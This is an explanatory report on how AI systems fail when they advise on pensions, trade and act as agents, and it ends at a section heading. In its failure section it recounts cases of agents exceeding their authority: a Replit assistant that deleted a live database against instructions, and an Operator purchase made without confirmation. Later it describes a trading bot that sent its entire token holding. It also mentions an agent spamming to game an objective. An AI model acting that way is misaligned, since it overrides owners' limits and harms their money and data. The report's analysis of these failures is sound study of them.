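# How AI systems fail when they manage money, plan economies and control machines

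## What it means to hand a decision to an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) now takes part in decisions that people used to make, such as how to invest a pension, which benefit claims to investigate and when to brake a car. People began handing decisions to machines before AI. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for undersea machines operated from a distance, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the levels of driving automation that regulators and industry use today back to that scale. Software can now take over more of a job. A language model, which is an AI model that is trained on text and answers or acts by generating text, can carry a task from the first search to the final order.

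A decision is consequential when an error in it causes large or hard-to-reverse harm to money, livelihoods, health or safety. Size means how much harm is done and how many people it reaches. Reversibility means how hard the harm is to undo, if it can be undone at all. Speed means how soon the damage follows the decision, and so how long anyone has to notice the error. A poor pension allocation does its damage over years, a bad stock order in seconds, and a wrong steering command in under a second.

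The EU's AI Act already requires the European Commission to weigh size and reversibility before it adds a use to the list of high-risk AI. Under *Article 7*, the Commission must consider how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect and how easily someone could correct the outcome. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to correct. The article doesn't list speed as a criterion, but it does list whether a human can override the system, which depends on speed because the person has to act before the harm is done.

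Colorado's law *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* uses the same phrase more narrowly. It covers decisions about individuals in certain areas. National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists these as employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services. The law does not cover a trading desk's order or a valve setting, however much damage either could do.

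Whether financial harm should rank below physical harm is debatable. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) puts healthcare and critical infrastructure in a top tier of irreversible harm, and the management of financial accounts one tier down, as significant but recoverable. That seems to understate how permanent financial losses can be. A bank can return a mistaken payment, but a retiree who sold at the bottom of a market and missed the recovery has no one to reclaim the money from.

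### Advise, drive, act

An AI system *advises* when a person uses its output to make a decision. For example, a savings app might warn a user that their pension holds too many shares and leave them to decide whether to sell. The system *drives* the decision when a person approves what it has in effect already decided, as when software ranks grant applications for a city budget and an official approves the top forty in an afternoon. It *acts* when its output takes effect without a person approving it first, as when a controller shuts a valve because the pressure has risen.

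Driving is the hardest of these to recognise, because a human formally makes the decision. It helps to check how often the person changes the outcome, and whether they have the time and information to do so. If someone has approved 10,000 proposals and rejected none, the system may be excellent, or the person may have stopped reading the proposals.

The Colorado law makes a similar division. It covers technology whose output serves to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual, according to the law firm Lowenstein. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a finer scale with five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. When the user is an operator or a collaborator, the system mostly advises. When the user is a consultant, the system leads and the user gives feedback, so the system is close to driving. An approver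 intervenes only at specified risky steps, so the system drives those steps and acts on everything else. An observer can only watch.

Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, because a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every step. In practice, the level of autonomy changes after the developer has set it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of the company's coding agent let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. Some of the difference in manual approval may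 be a selection effect, since people who distrust an agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

### Rules, trained models and agents

Systems that make decisions for people turn information into action in three ways. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) describes these as automating rules, predictions and whole workflows.

A fixed-rule system follows instructions that a person wrote in advance, such as selling shares down to 60% of a portfolio whenever they rise above 65%. It applies the rule the same way every time, so an engineer can read it and know what the system will do, even when following the rule makes no sense.

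A model trained for one task has no such readable rule. Developers fit it to past examples, and it converts each new case into a score or a forecast, such as a 0.83 chance that a claim is fraudulent. Somebody then has to choose the score above which the office investigates, and that choice can matter as much as the model.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as placing an order, as well as giving answers. A language-model agent starts from a goal in ordinary words and picks the steps to reach it. According to Syed and colleagues, it breaks the goal into sub-tasks, calls tools or other software, observes the results, updates its plan and repeats until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition.

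Many institutions combine all three. A language model might read the news, a trained model forecast the risk and a fixed rule split the resulting order into small pieces. Gong divides a financial agent into four layers (data, reasoning, strategy, and execution with control) and separates what the system recommends from what it executes. Approval rules, position limits and other checks lie between the two, so two firms whose agents produce the same recommendation can make very different trades.

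The connections between an AI agent's parts often fail. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects. The most common root causes were data in a format the receiving software didn't expect (28.0%) and changes in other software the agent relied on (21.9%). The faults came from developers' bug reports, which are less likely to include bad decisions that don't cause a crash, so these figures probably overstate how common connection failures are relative to bad decisions.

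### The decision loop and its eight failures

Each kind of system works in the same loop as a human clerk. Someone sets an objective. The system receives inputs and reaches a decision, which leads to an action. The action affects the world, which changes the next inputs. Overseers monitor the loop and can interrupt it.

| Failure | Place on the loop | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Objective | The system pursues a measurable stand-in that parts from what its owner wants |
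| Wrong inputs | Inputs | The system acts on data that are false, stale, missing, misread or invented |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Decision | Circumstances are unlike those of the system's training or testing |
| Exceeded authority | Action | The system does something its owner did not permit or did not mean to permit |
| Feedback | Effect on the world | The decision changes the world it rested on, so the forecast behind it stops being true |
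| Compounding error | Many turns of one loop | Small mistakes carry forward and grow over a long chain of decisions |
| Correlated failure | Many loops at once | Many systems make the same mistake at the same time because they share a model, data or rules |
| Failed oversight | Oversight | The person or mechanism meant to catch an error does not catch it |

Wrong inputs and unfamiliar conditions can cause failures that look the same from outside, but only the first kind can be fixed by correcting the input. If a cooling system's thermometer sticks at 20°C during a heatwave, an accurate reading would fix the system's decision. If the thermometer correctly reads 47°C but the training data stopped at 40°C, there is no input error to correct, and the system is operating outside the range it was trained on.

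A wrong objective and exceeded authority need different repairs. Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends spam to maximise "email responses". The agent may have had clear permission to send email, but it needs a different target. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts two cases of exceeded authority. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. An enforced permission would have stopped both actions. The distinction is not sharp, since few owners mean to permit spam either.

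Compounding error and feedback both build up over time. If a warehouse robot estimates its position from the turns of its wheels and adds a millimetre of error with each estimate, the error compounds even though the warehouse hasn't changed. Feedback can begin without any mistake. A navigation app can correctly identify an empty road, then fill it by sending everyone down it.

Feedback is also easy to confuse with correlated failure. A thousand funds selling on the same morning because they share a faulty model is a correlated failure, even if the price holds. There is also feedback if the price falls and the fall sets off more selling. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considered both many agents responding to similar information and agents interacting across institutions in November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Gong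 proposes measuring the correlated part as the average correlation between pairs of participants' executed actions, and expects it to rise with shared signals and suppliers and fall as models become more diverse.

Failed oversight always accompanies another failure, because there has to be an error to miss. People confuse it with exceeded authority because a control fails in both. Suppose an agent proposes a ruinous purchase and its owner clicks "approve" without reading the request. The agent stayed within its authority because it had permission, but the owner's review failed. Syed and colleagues list two common reasons such reviews fail: approval fatigue, when requests arrive faster than anyone can weigh them, and automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgement.

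### One error in a thousand

Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of error in each decision. The chance that it gets any one decision right is 0.999. If the errors are independent, the chance that it gets 1,000 decisions right in a row is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is about 0.37. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

The chance of at least one error passes 99% after 5,000 decisions. To keep the chance of any error in 1,000 decisions to 1%, the system could err only about once in 100,000 decisions.

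How much the 63% matters depends on whether errors can be undone. On average, the 1,000 decisions contain one error. If they are savings transfers, and the bank can undo a wrong one for $20, errors cost two cents per decision, which hardly matters. If each error instead sells a pension holding at a loss of $50,000 that can't be recovered, the same error rate costs $50 per decision. When errors can kill people, an average is the wrong measure. Rabanser and colleagues calculate risk as the chance of a violation times its expected severity, but they leave this figure out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and catastrophically 1% of the time could still have a good average score. They note that aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

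The calculation's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes a version of this calculation in which a 1% error rate per token (a word or piece of a word) leaves a 100-token text only a 37% chance of being correct. It argues that errors concentrate in a small number of key tokens and that models often correct themselves midway. By contrast, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that the more errors a model's earlier turns contained, the more it made later. This happened in larger models too, but models that generate reasoning before they answer largely avoided it.

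Sharing a model breaks independence more drastically. If 1,000 households ask the same model the same question and all get the same answer, the chance that any of them gets a wrong answer falls from 63% to 0.1%, but if one household gets a wrong answer, all 1,000 do. The average is still one error per 1,000 answers, so a regulator who looked only at the average would see no difference between this case and one with independent errors.

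Delegation also increases risk because it removes the person who could check an output before it takes effect and stop an irreversible error. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy had risen much faster. In their simulated customer-service tasks, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

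### How much systems act today

In finance, AI still mostly advises. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, asked firms about this in a survey published in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents.

| What firms let agents do | Share of firms |
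|---|---|
| Support a human decision | 80% |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

At most 9% expected to have agents executing trades, starting payments or approving customer outcomes within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on the Financial Times. Worldwide, 52% of the financial firms in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) were adopting agents, and 23% had gone beyond pilots.

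These are firms' descriptions of themselves. Anthropic instead studied a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, nearly half were software work, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and the company could not tell whether a trade in the data was real or simulated. Delegation has gone further elsewhere. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers, and some brokerage accounts now accept orders from a customer's AI agent.

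### Worse than what?

A count of failures means little without the same count for whatever the system replaces. An agent that misroutes 30 of 10,000 payments is an improvement if the clerks before it misrouted 80. Often the right comparison is with an older machine, such as a thermostat or a rule-based fraud filter. Where AI advises or drives, the right comparison is between how people do with the system and without it.

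Such comparisons go wrong easily. The work may differ in difficulty. In Anthropic's data, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, so a higher error rate among unsupervised agents could partly reflect harder work. The answer key may also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a standard customer-service test because earlier researchers had found errors in them, and measured accuracy was significantly higher on the remaining tasks. Human mistakes may also be undercounted, because software can log every action, while a clerk's mistake may be noticed only when a customer complains.

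Even in a fair comparison, a lower average error rate does not by itself make the model the safer choice, because a shared model can make one mistake everywhere at once, while a thousand clerks make different mistakes on different days. Keeping the human can also do harm, and the AI Act requires the Commission to weigh the size and likelihood of a system's benefits. Where the clerks misrouted 80 payments and the agent would have misrouted 30, refusing the agent leaves 50 more customers with a payment in the wrong account.

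## Managing a retirement portfolio

Saving for retirement is a series of linked decisions that can run for sixty years. An adviser has to learn the saver's situation, set a savings rate, choose a mix of assets, rebalance it as markets move, respond to shocks such as job loss, and draw the money down after the saver retires. Mistakes take a long time to show. Someone who saves too little at 30 may not find out until 60, when few working years are left to make up the difference.

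Language models mostly advise on these decisions, since the saver still places the orders. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites industry surveys in which around half of adults in the US and the UK had used a language model for financial guidance. The paper also simulates people following such advice throughout their lives.

### Simulating a lifetime of advice

Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to write three prompts each: a description of their finances, a request for advice on how much to spend over the next year, and a request for advice on investing. They then simulated 1,000 people who start work at 22, retire at 65 and die by 90. For each simulated year, they gave each person the prompts of a real respondent of similar age, income and employment status, replacing the respondent's figures with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 answered the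 prompts, a smaller model turned the answer into dollar amounts to spend and invest, and the simulation then drew that year's pay, job changes and market returns. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results, as did the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, which the researchers added in a July 2026 revision.

The study compared the results with what respondents said they already did with their money. It also used a life-cycle model, the standard economic account of how people spread spending over their lives by saving in good years and drawing on savings in bad ones. Finally, it tested a structured "academic" prompt, which gave the AI full details of the person's finances and asked for professional advice.

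The simulated people follow every recommendation exactly, which real people rarely do. The AI also starts each year with no memory of its earlier advice, so a saver who continues one conversation from year to year might get more consistent answers.

### Learning the saver's situation

People tell an AI adviser very little. Respondents described their finances in 43 words on average, and only 34% mentioned a dollar amount. GPT-5.2 made up for some of this by raising subjects they had left out. Liquidity (money the saver can get at quickly) came up in 83% of its answers, though only 6% of respondents had mentioned it. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (McCreadie, 2025), a lab study with 64 participants, found that AI advisers often matched human ones at drawing out preferences. They did worse when a person's wishes conflicted, and an adviser that misjudged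 someone's preferences could steer them towards unsuitable assets.

A bigger problem, reported in *One Size Fits None* (2026), is that the client's stated tolerance for risk largely determined the models' investment advice, while age, income, investment horizon and need for cash had little effect. A single recommendation doesn't reveal this, because each one looks reasonable for the person who asked.

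*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI investment advice changes when a person's answer to a question about risk is unreliable. A US survey had asked the same people the same four-level risk question in 2007 and 2009, and 41% answered differently the second time. The researchers gave seven current models the profiles of 800 of these households and changed only the risk answer. Where the answer had changed, the recommended share in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by at most 4.2 points. Some people had probably changed their minds for good reason, because the 2008 crash fell between the two interviews. But answers collected six months apart, with no crisis in between, moved the average advice about as much.

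Some movement is right, because the answer does carry information. Bakshi and colleagues estimate how much with a formula from the theory of psychological testing:

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the reliability of the answer (the share of its variation that reflects people's true attitudes), and R² is the share that an adviser could already predict from facts such as age and wealth. With ρ = 0.47 and R² = 0.21, λ is about 0.33, so a one-level change in the answer should shift the adviser's estimate of the client's attitude by only a third of a level. By this measure, the swings were 2.4 to 3.3 times too large. The calculation assumes that when a prompt describes the answer as very reliable, the model's advice varies with the answer as it would with the client's true attitude.

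Warning the models that the answer was noisy had the side effect of raising the recommended stock share from 4% to 22% for clients unwilling to take any risk. Asking a clarifying question worked much better. In a scripted test, one question cut the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client corrected the answer, and the advice still changed when the client confirmed a real change. A saver can run a similar check by asking again with the neighbouring risk answer. If the stock share jumps by 20 points or more, the portfolio depends heavily on an answer they may have chosen in a few seconds.

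### Setting a savings rate

AI advice on saving clearly improves on what many people do. More than 20% of survey respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, while nearly all the simulated savers who followed AI advice had passed that amount by age 30. These savers typically reached retirement with over $1 million.

GPT-5.2 advises people to save more than the life-cycle model recommends. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the weight a person gives to next year's wellbeing relative to this year's, which is normally a little below 1. GPT-5.2's advice best fits a value of 1.044, which describes someone who cares more about next year than this year. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that high targets may compensate for people's tendency to miss them. But a saver who follows the advice exactly goes without things in their thirties that they could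 have afforded.

About 31% of the recommended savings rates were multiples of 10%, which suggests a rule of thumb more than a calculation. With the academic prompt, that share fell to about 15%. A saver told to "save 20%" can ask what retirement income that rate would provide, then ask for a recommendation again with a different salary to see whether the rate changes.

Another easy check is to ask a second chatbot. University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* describes a comparison in which chatbots gave different advice on emergency savings, portfolios and retirement withdrawals. Vereckey's *Want to use AI to plan your retirement?* reports that Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, recommends having several models criticise one another and making each state its assumptions and what information it lacks. This will catch an error made by one model more reliably than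 an error they all make. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash relied on much the same rules of thumb, so a saver who asked both could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

### Choosing the mix of assets

One-third of respondents owned no stocks. If people followed the advice, over 99% would own stocks, mostly through diversified funds. The average share held in stocks would be about 65%, and it would fall gradually after age 45. Savers who held individual stocks, or assets such as gold and cryptocurrency, had only 2–3% of their money in each kind.

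Earlier chatbots gave much riskier advice. In *Biased echoes*, published in PLOS One, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann asked ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and an early Gemini 270 times how to invest $10,000, varying the investor's age and risk tolerance. The recommended stock holdings were over 93% American, compared with 59% in a global index fund. More than half of the money went into single companies or actively managed funds, which usually charge higher fees. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 showed the same pattern. Asking ChatGPT to avoid common mistakes such as poor diversification reduced most of these risks, but still left about 80% in US assets.

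It would have been hard to tell that these portfolios were risky. About 95% of the answers included a disclaimer, and over the next 18 months the ChatGPT and Gemini portfolios did no worse than the index fund after adjusting for volatility. Winder and colleagues attribute this to a boom in technology shares, which the portfolios held too many of.

The newer results look much better on stock-picking, though the studies asked different questions. Winder and colleagues asked for a table with ticker symbols, which may have encouraged the models to name individual companies. It is less clear whether the American bias has gone, because the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues has only one diversified stock fund and cannot record which countries it holds. A saver can look up each recommended fund's country weights, largest holdings and annual fee, and compare them with those of a global index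 fund.

Current models can also be too cautious. When Bakshi and colleagues described 100 households as completely unwilling to take financial risk, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of them, whatever their age, wealth or investment horizon. A retiree might reasonably want that, but a 30-year-old could get decades of low returns because of one answer on a questionnaire.

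### Rebalancing

Once a saver has chosen a mix, markets start to change it. Suppose someone invests $100,000, with 60% in stocks earning 7% a year and 40% in bonds earning 2%, and never rebalances. After 20 years:

- stocks: $60,000 × 1.07^20 ≈ $232,000
- bonds: $40,000 × 1.02^20 ≈ $59,000

Stocks are now about 80% of the portfolio. If they fall by 40%, the saver loses 0.8 × 40% = 32% of the portfolio's value, compared with 0.6 × 40% = 24% for someone who had rebalanced to 60/40 every year.

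The drifting portfolio grew more before the crash, to about $292,000, compared with about $265,000 for the rebalanced one. After the crash, they were worth about $199,000 and $202,000. Drift doesn't always leave savers poorer, and without the crash this saver would have had more money. But drift exposes savers to a risk they never chose, and that risk is largest around retirement, when they can no longer wait for a recovery or earn the money back.

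AI advice largely lets market returns shift the share of a portfolio held in stocks. Choukhmane and colleagues compared the actual change in each simulated person's stock share with the change that market returns alone would have caused. The slope relating the two would be 0 if the advice fully undid the market's effect and 1 if it undid none of it. For GPT-5.2, it was 1.01. An earlier study of real households had found a slope of about 0.5, so people who followed the advice would rebalance less than people already do.

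Better prompting didn't help. The slope was 1.00 with the academic prompt, and the drift persisted when Choukhmane and colleagues supplied the person's current holdings and skipped the translation by a second model. This is probably because the AI tends to recommend where new savings should go without changing existing investments. New savings can correct a small portfolio, but $10,000 a year has little effect on a portfolio of $300,000.

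The error compounds, and it is easy to miss because each year's advice looks sensible. The saver can write down the target mix and check the portfolio against it once a year, or ask directly what to sell. A fixed-rule system can also rebalance the portfolio without a language model.

### Job loss and falling markets

When a simulated person lost their job, their income fell by about half, and following GPT-5.2's advice cut their spending by about half as well. In the life-cycle model, spending barely falls because people use their savings to cover the gap. GPT-5.2 had advised people for years to build an emergency fund, but its advice after a job loss did not make proper use of that fund.

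Real households also cut back sharply after losing a job, so this is no worse than ordinary behaviour, but it can still cause needless hardship. Someone with $40,000 in the bank whose pay drops from $60,000 to $30,000 could keep up their old spending for more than a year. The academic prompt produced a smaller cut and a faster recovery. A saver who has just lost a job should therefore state how much cash they have and ask how many months it would last, before asking for a budget.

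An adviser also needs to keep frightened clients from selling at the bottom when markets fall. Lo asked ChatGPT what to do after losing more than 25% of one's life savings in stocks. In 2022, GPT-3.5 replied in a neutral tone and made a suggestion that would have been wrong for most investors. GPT-5.2 began with sympathy and told the user to slow down, which impressed Lo. A calm reply is useful, but one conversation can't show whether people who receive one keep their shares.

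### Drawing the money down

In retirement, the advice becomes too cautious again. More than 98% of recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of the person's assets, in line with a well-known rule of thumb, while withdrawals in the life-cycle model were almost never that low. A retiree who starts with $1 million and takes out 4% of the balance each year withdraws $40,000 in the first year. If the rest earns 5% a year, the balance keeps growing, and the retiree dies with more than $1 million.

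How bad this is depends on what the retiree wants. The life-cycle model assumes that everyone dies by 90 and leaves out any wish to pass money on, so it leads to faster spending than a person who fears living to 100 would choose. But respondents rarely mentioned leaving an inheritance. With the academic prompt, only 9% of withdrawals stayed at or below 4%, so the AI can evidently produce a less cautious plan when it has all the relevant information. A retiree could check whether they are living on less than they need to by asking how much money would be left at 90.

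### Why two savers get different advice

Choukhmane and colleagues also reran the simulation using only one group's prompts at a time, keeping pay, job losses and market returns the same in each run. Any difference in the results therefore comes from the prompts and the answers to them.

| Whose prompts | Wealth at age 60 | Amount saved | Average share in risky assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with low financial literacy, compared with high | 4.1% lower (about $46,000) | No significant difference | 2.4 points lower |
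| People who had not used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | 5.7% lower (about $100,000) | 4.3% lower | No significant difference |
| Women, compared with men | 4.1% lower (about $60,000) | No significant difference | 3.5 points lower |

A gap like this can arise because people ask different things or because the AI answers the same question differently depending on who asks. To separate these causes for gender, the researchers took the 83% of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to each. Because the labels were random, any difference in answers between the two labels must come from how the AI treats the stated gender. If men's and women's prompts still get different answers under the same label, the difference must come from what they wrote.

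In this test, prompts written by women and labelled female led to 1.46 points less in risky assets than prompts written by men and labelled male. The wording of the prompts accounted for 0.92 points of the gap, or roughly two-thirds, and the AI's response to the label accounted for the other 0.54. Women more often used words such as "family" and "grocery", while men more often used words such as "strategy" and "crypto", according to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026).

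The gender label's effect may come from a stereotype in the training data or from a fair estimate of how much risk women want to take on average. Even a fair estimate can be wrong for the woman asking, and the AI's answer doesn't disclose it. She could detect this by removing any mention of her gender and asking again. Race labels left GPT-5.2's recommendations essentially unchanged, but the Star-Telegram reported that the University of Georgia comparison suggested some chatbots might give biased advice by race or gender.

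A developer can test for the label effect and train it away, but the larger part of the gap would remain because it comes from what people think to mention. An adviser that asked every client the same questions before answering would probably reduce that part more than a better model would.

### Handing the whole job to agents

In *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026), who run companies in this business, propose going much further for large investors such as pension funds. In their design, 44 AI agents do all the analysis under an investment policy statement, which sets the fund's goals and limits. One agent judges the state of the economy, others forecast the return on each type of asset, and 21 more each build a portfolio by a different method, then review and vote on one another's work. A chief investment officer agent combines the portfolios and writes a memo for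 the human committee to approve. Because the committee sees a finished recommendation, the system drives the decision in practice.

Ang and colleagues ran the system once, in March 2026. It put 44.9% in stocks, and this mix would have fallen by at most 25.6% between 1996 and 2026, compared with 34.3% for a 60/40 portfolio. They say the smaller fall mostly reflects holding fewer stocks and is not evidence of skill, partly because the language models' training data covers what happened in those years. Even with live results, it would take a long time to distinguish skill from luck.

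The same run missed two of the fund's own targets. Its expected volatility was below the intended range, and the 25.6% fall exceeded a stated limit of 25%. Both are soft targets, which the agents may miss if they explain why in the memo, though a trustee might reasonably expect a "maximum drawdown limit" to be firmer.

*The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026), an opinion article on the blog of CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, argues that such a system is much further from real use than its designers suggest. One worry is that an early mistake spreads because later agents accept it as fact. This could happen in this design because every later agent receives the first agent's view of the economy. But some of the 21 methods, such as splitting the money equally, ignore forecasts and would pass on less of the error.

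The article also warns that agents built on the same language model tend to endorse each other's work, so a vote can look like independent scrutiny when it isn't. Ang and colleagues accept that shared errors could turn 21 methods into "a single hidden bet", and suggest using models from several developers. In their run, though, the vote had little influence on how the money was allocated. The method the agents ranked first received 3.1% of the weight and the one they ranked 19th received 11.1%, because the CIO agent preferred portfolios close to the average of all the others. Ang and colleagues defend this as intentional, but it means the CIO agent's judgement affected the allocation more than the debate did.

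The sharpest disagreement is over an agent that rewrites other agents' code and instructions after comparing their forecasts with results. Ang and colleagues would bar it from editing the policy statement and require human approval for changes above a certain size. The CFA Institute article cites evidence that minor changes to an agent's instructions can greatly alter its behaviour. If so, the size of an edit is a poor guide to its danger, and testing the whole system after every change would be safer.

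### Compared with no advice, or with a human adviser

Many of the faults above matter less if the alternative is no plan. A person with all their savings in a bank account would gain far more from a roughly suitable stock fund than they would lose from a rounded savings rate. The gaps of 4–6% between groups are also small compared with the cost of some human advice. A 1% annual fee on a portfolio that earns 5% a year leaves a saver with about 25% less after 30 years.

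Human advice can have the same problems. Choukhmane and colleagues cite research that found high costs, conflicts of interest and misconduct among professional advisers, as well as different advice for men and women. Bakshi and colleagues cite a study in which human advisers often gave similar portfolios to clients with different profiles. However, a human adviser may owe the client a legal duty that a chatbot does not.

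The case for AI advice weakens if people don't keep following it. Choukhmane and colleagues found that asking AI for advice once would raise the share of respondents who own stocks by only 5 to 10 percentage points. The much larger gains in their simulation come from following the advice every year for decades, and they did not measure whether people do this.

Some cheap alternatives also need no chatbot, such as a target-date fund, which moves from stocks to bonds as retirement approaches and rebalances itself. Someone with no investments has a lot to gain from asking a chatbot where to start, and that fund would be a good answer. The benefit is much smaller for people who already own one, and they could end up worse off if they swap it for a set of funds they have to rebalance themselves.

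## Letting an agent trade, spend and run a business

A saver who asks a chatbot for a portfolio still has to place the orders, but an agent with access to a brokerage account can place them itself. A mistake can therefore take effect before anyone has read it, and it changes the account on which the agent bases its next decision. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) lists five companies that introduced trading agents for ordinary US customers this year: Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull.

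### How Robinhood's agentic accounts work

Robinhood, a brokerage app with about 29 million customers, has let them connect their own AI agents since 27 May 2026. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI models operate external software. Robinhood (2026) said at launch that the customer puts money in a separate account for the agent, which can trade only with that money. The customer gets a phone notification whenever the agent trades, can watch a live record of its activity and can disconnect the agent at any time. With a matching credit card, the agent gets its own virtual card with a spending limit, and the customer can choose to approve each purchase.

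The separate account is a hard limit and probably protects customers more than any other safeguard here, because the agent can't lose money held outside it. Notifications protect customers less because they arrive after the trade, when they can only help prevent further mistakes. Even with a separate account, a connected agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*.

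Whether an agent can trade on its own depends on the approval setting. An outside agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to. An early list of agent tools in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* includes one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings and another that places the order, so an agent could apparently skip the warnings. In September, Robinhood added agents built into its own app and switched on approval of every trade for them by default (Robinhood, 2026). The company was still rolling out approvals for outside agents when Finder reviewed the accounts after that launch.

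Customers will have a reason to switch approvals off. Robinhood plans a feature called Loops, which repeats a strategy around the clock. If approvals stay on, an order the agent proposes at 3 a.m. has to wait until the customer wakes up.

The number of accounts has grown quickly from a small base. Customers had opened more than 70,000 by early July, according to The Information. By 29 September, more than 150,000 customers had one, or about 0.5% of Robinhood's customers. Finder has since reported about 200,000 customers and $1.6 billion of trades. This is around $8,000 of buying and selling per customer since May, so most people are risking modest sums. Roberts (2026) wrote in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, but Robinhood's figure is for uses of its tools, which include looking up a price. A Robinhood executive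 told The Information that some customers seemed to use the accounts mainly for research.

Under Robinhood's terms, the customer assumes all risk for the agent's trades, and the company does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. Robinhood prints the same disclaimer on the product page for the agents in its own app. It is harder to accept there than for an agent the customer brings from elsewhere, because Robinhood chooses which models to offer, supplies market data and sets the defaults. Roberts reports that Robinhood compares an agent's suggestions and actions to what a customer might get from asking the internet or a friend, but the agent can also place the order. US brokerage insurance covers assets that go missing when a broker fails, not trades the customer never intended.

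### The quarter-million-dollar tip

On 22 February 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small tip to a stranger on the social network X and instead sent its entire holding of a cryptocurrency token. Finder put the loss at about $250,000, a figure from the bot's own post that day, which ForkLog reproduced. Finder used the case as an example of a system misreading an instruction, but the bot's builder gives a different explanation.

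The builder, pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, had given the bot a wallet containing $50,000 and let it trade freely. A stranger then created a token in the bot's name and gave it 5% of the supply, or about 52 million tokens. The bot developed a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money online. The error happened in five steps:

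1. A tool name longer than 200 characters made the bot's conversation impossible to load, so the builder started a new one.
2. The bot's saved files survived, but the fact that it already owned 52 million tokens was recorded only in the lost conversation.
3. The bot read its old logs and resumed its habit of tipping, but didn't recover the balance.
4. When someone asked for about $320, the bot bought roughly $300 of tokens, checked its balance, saw 52 million and assumed it had just bought them all.
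5. It sent them all.

The bot didn't check its balance before the purchase. Subtracting that balance from the one afterwards would have given the right amount to send. The bot's software had a step that saved important facts before shortening a long conversation, but the step didn't run when a conversation crashed.

A check outside the model would have been more dependable than the builder's instruction to "make no mistakes", which doesn't prevent errors. If the wallet had refused any transfer above $1,000 without the builder's approval, the tokens would have stayed there regardless of the bot's error. Robinhood's agents couldn't make this particular mistake because, according to Finder, they can't transfer cryptocurrency.

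The bot's loss is hard to measure. The builder valued the tokens at about $450,000, and Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) valued them at about $442,000, but the recipient sold part of them for only about $40,000. Selling 5% of a new token's supply would probably push the price down long before the sale was finished. The bot's post is no more reliable, since it described the intended tip as four dollars when the stranger had asked for four units of the cryptocurrency Solana.

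### Why trading contests reveal little

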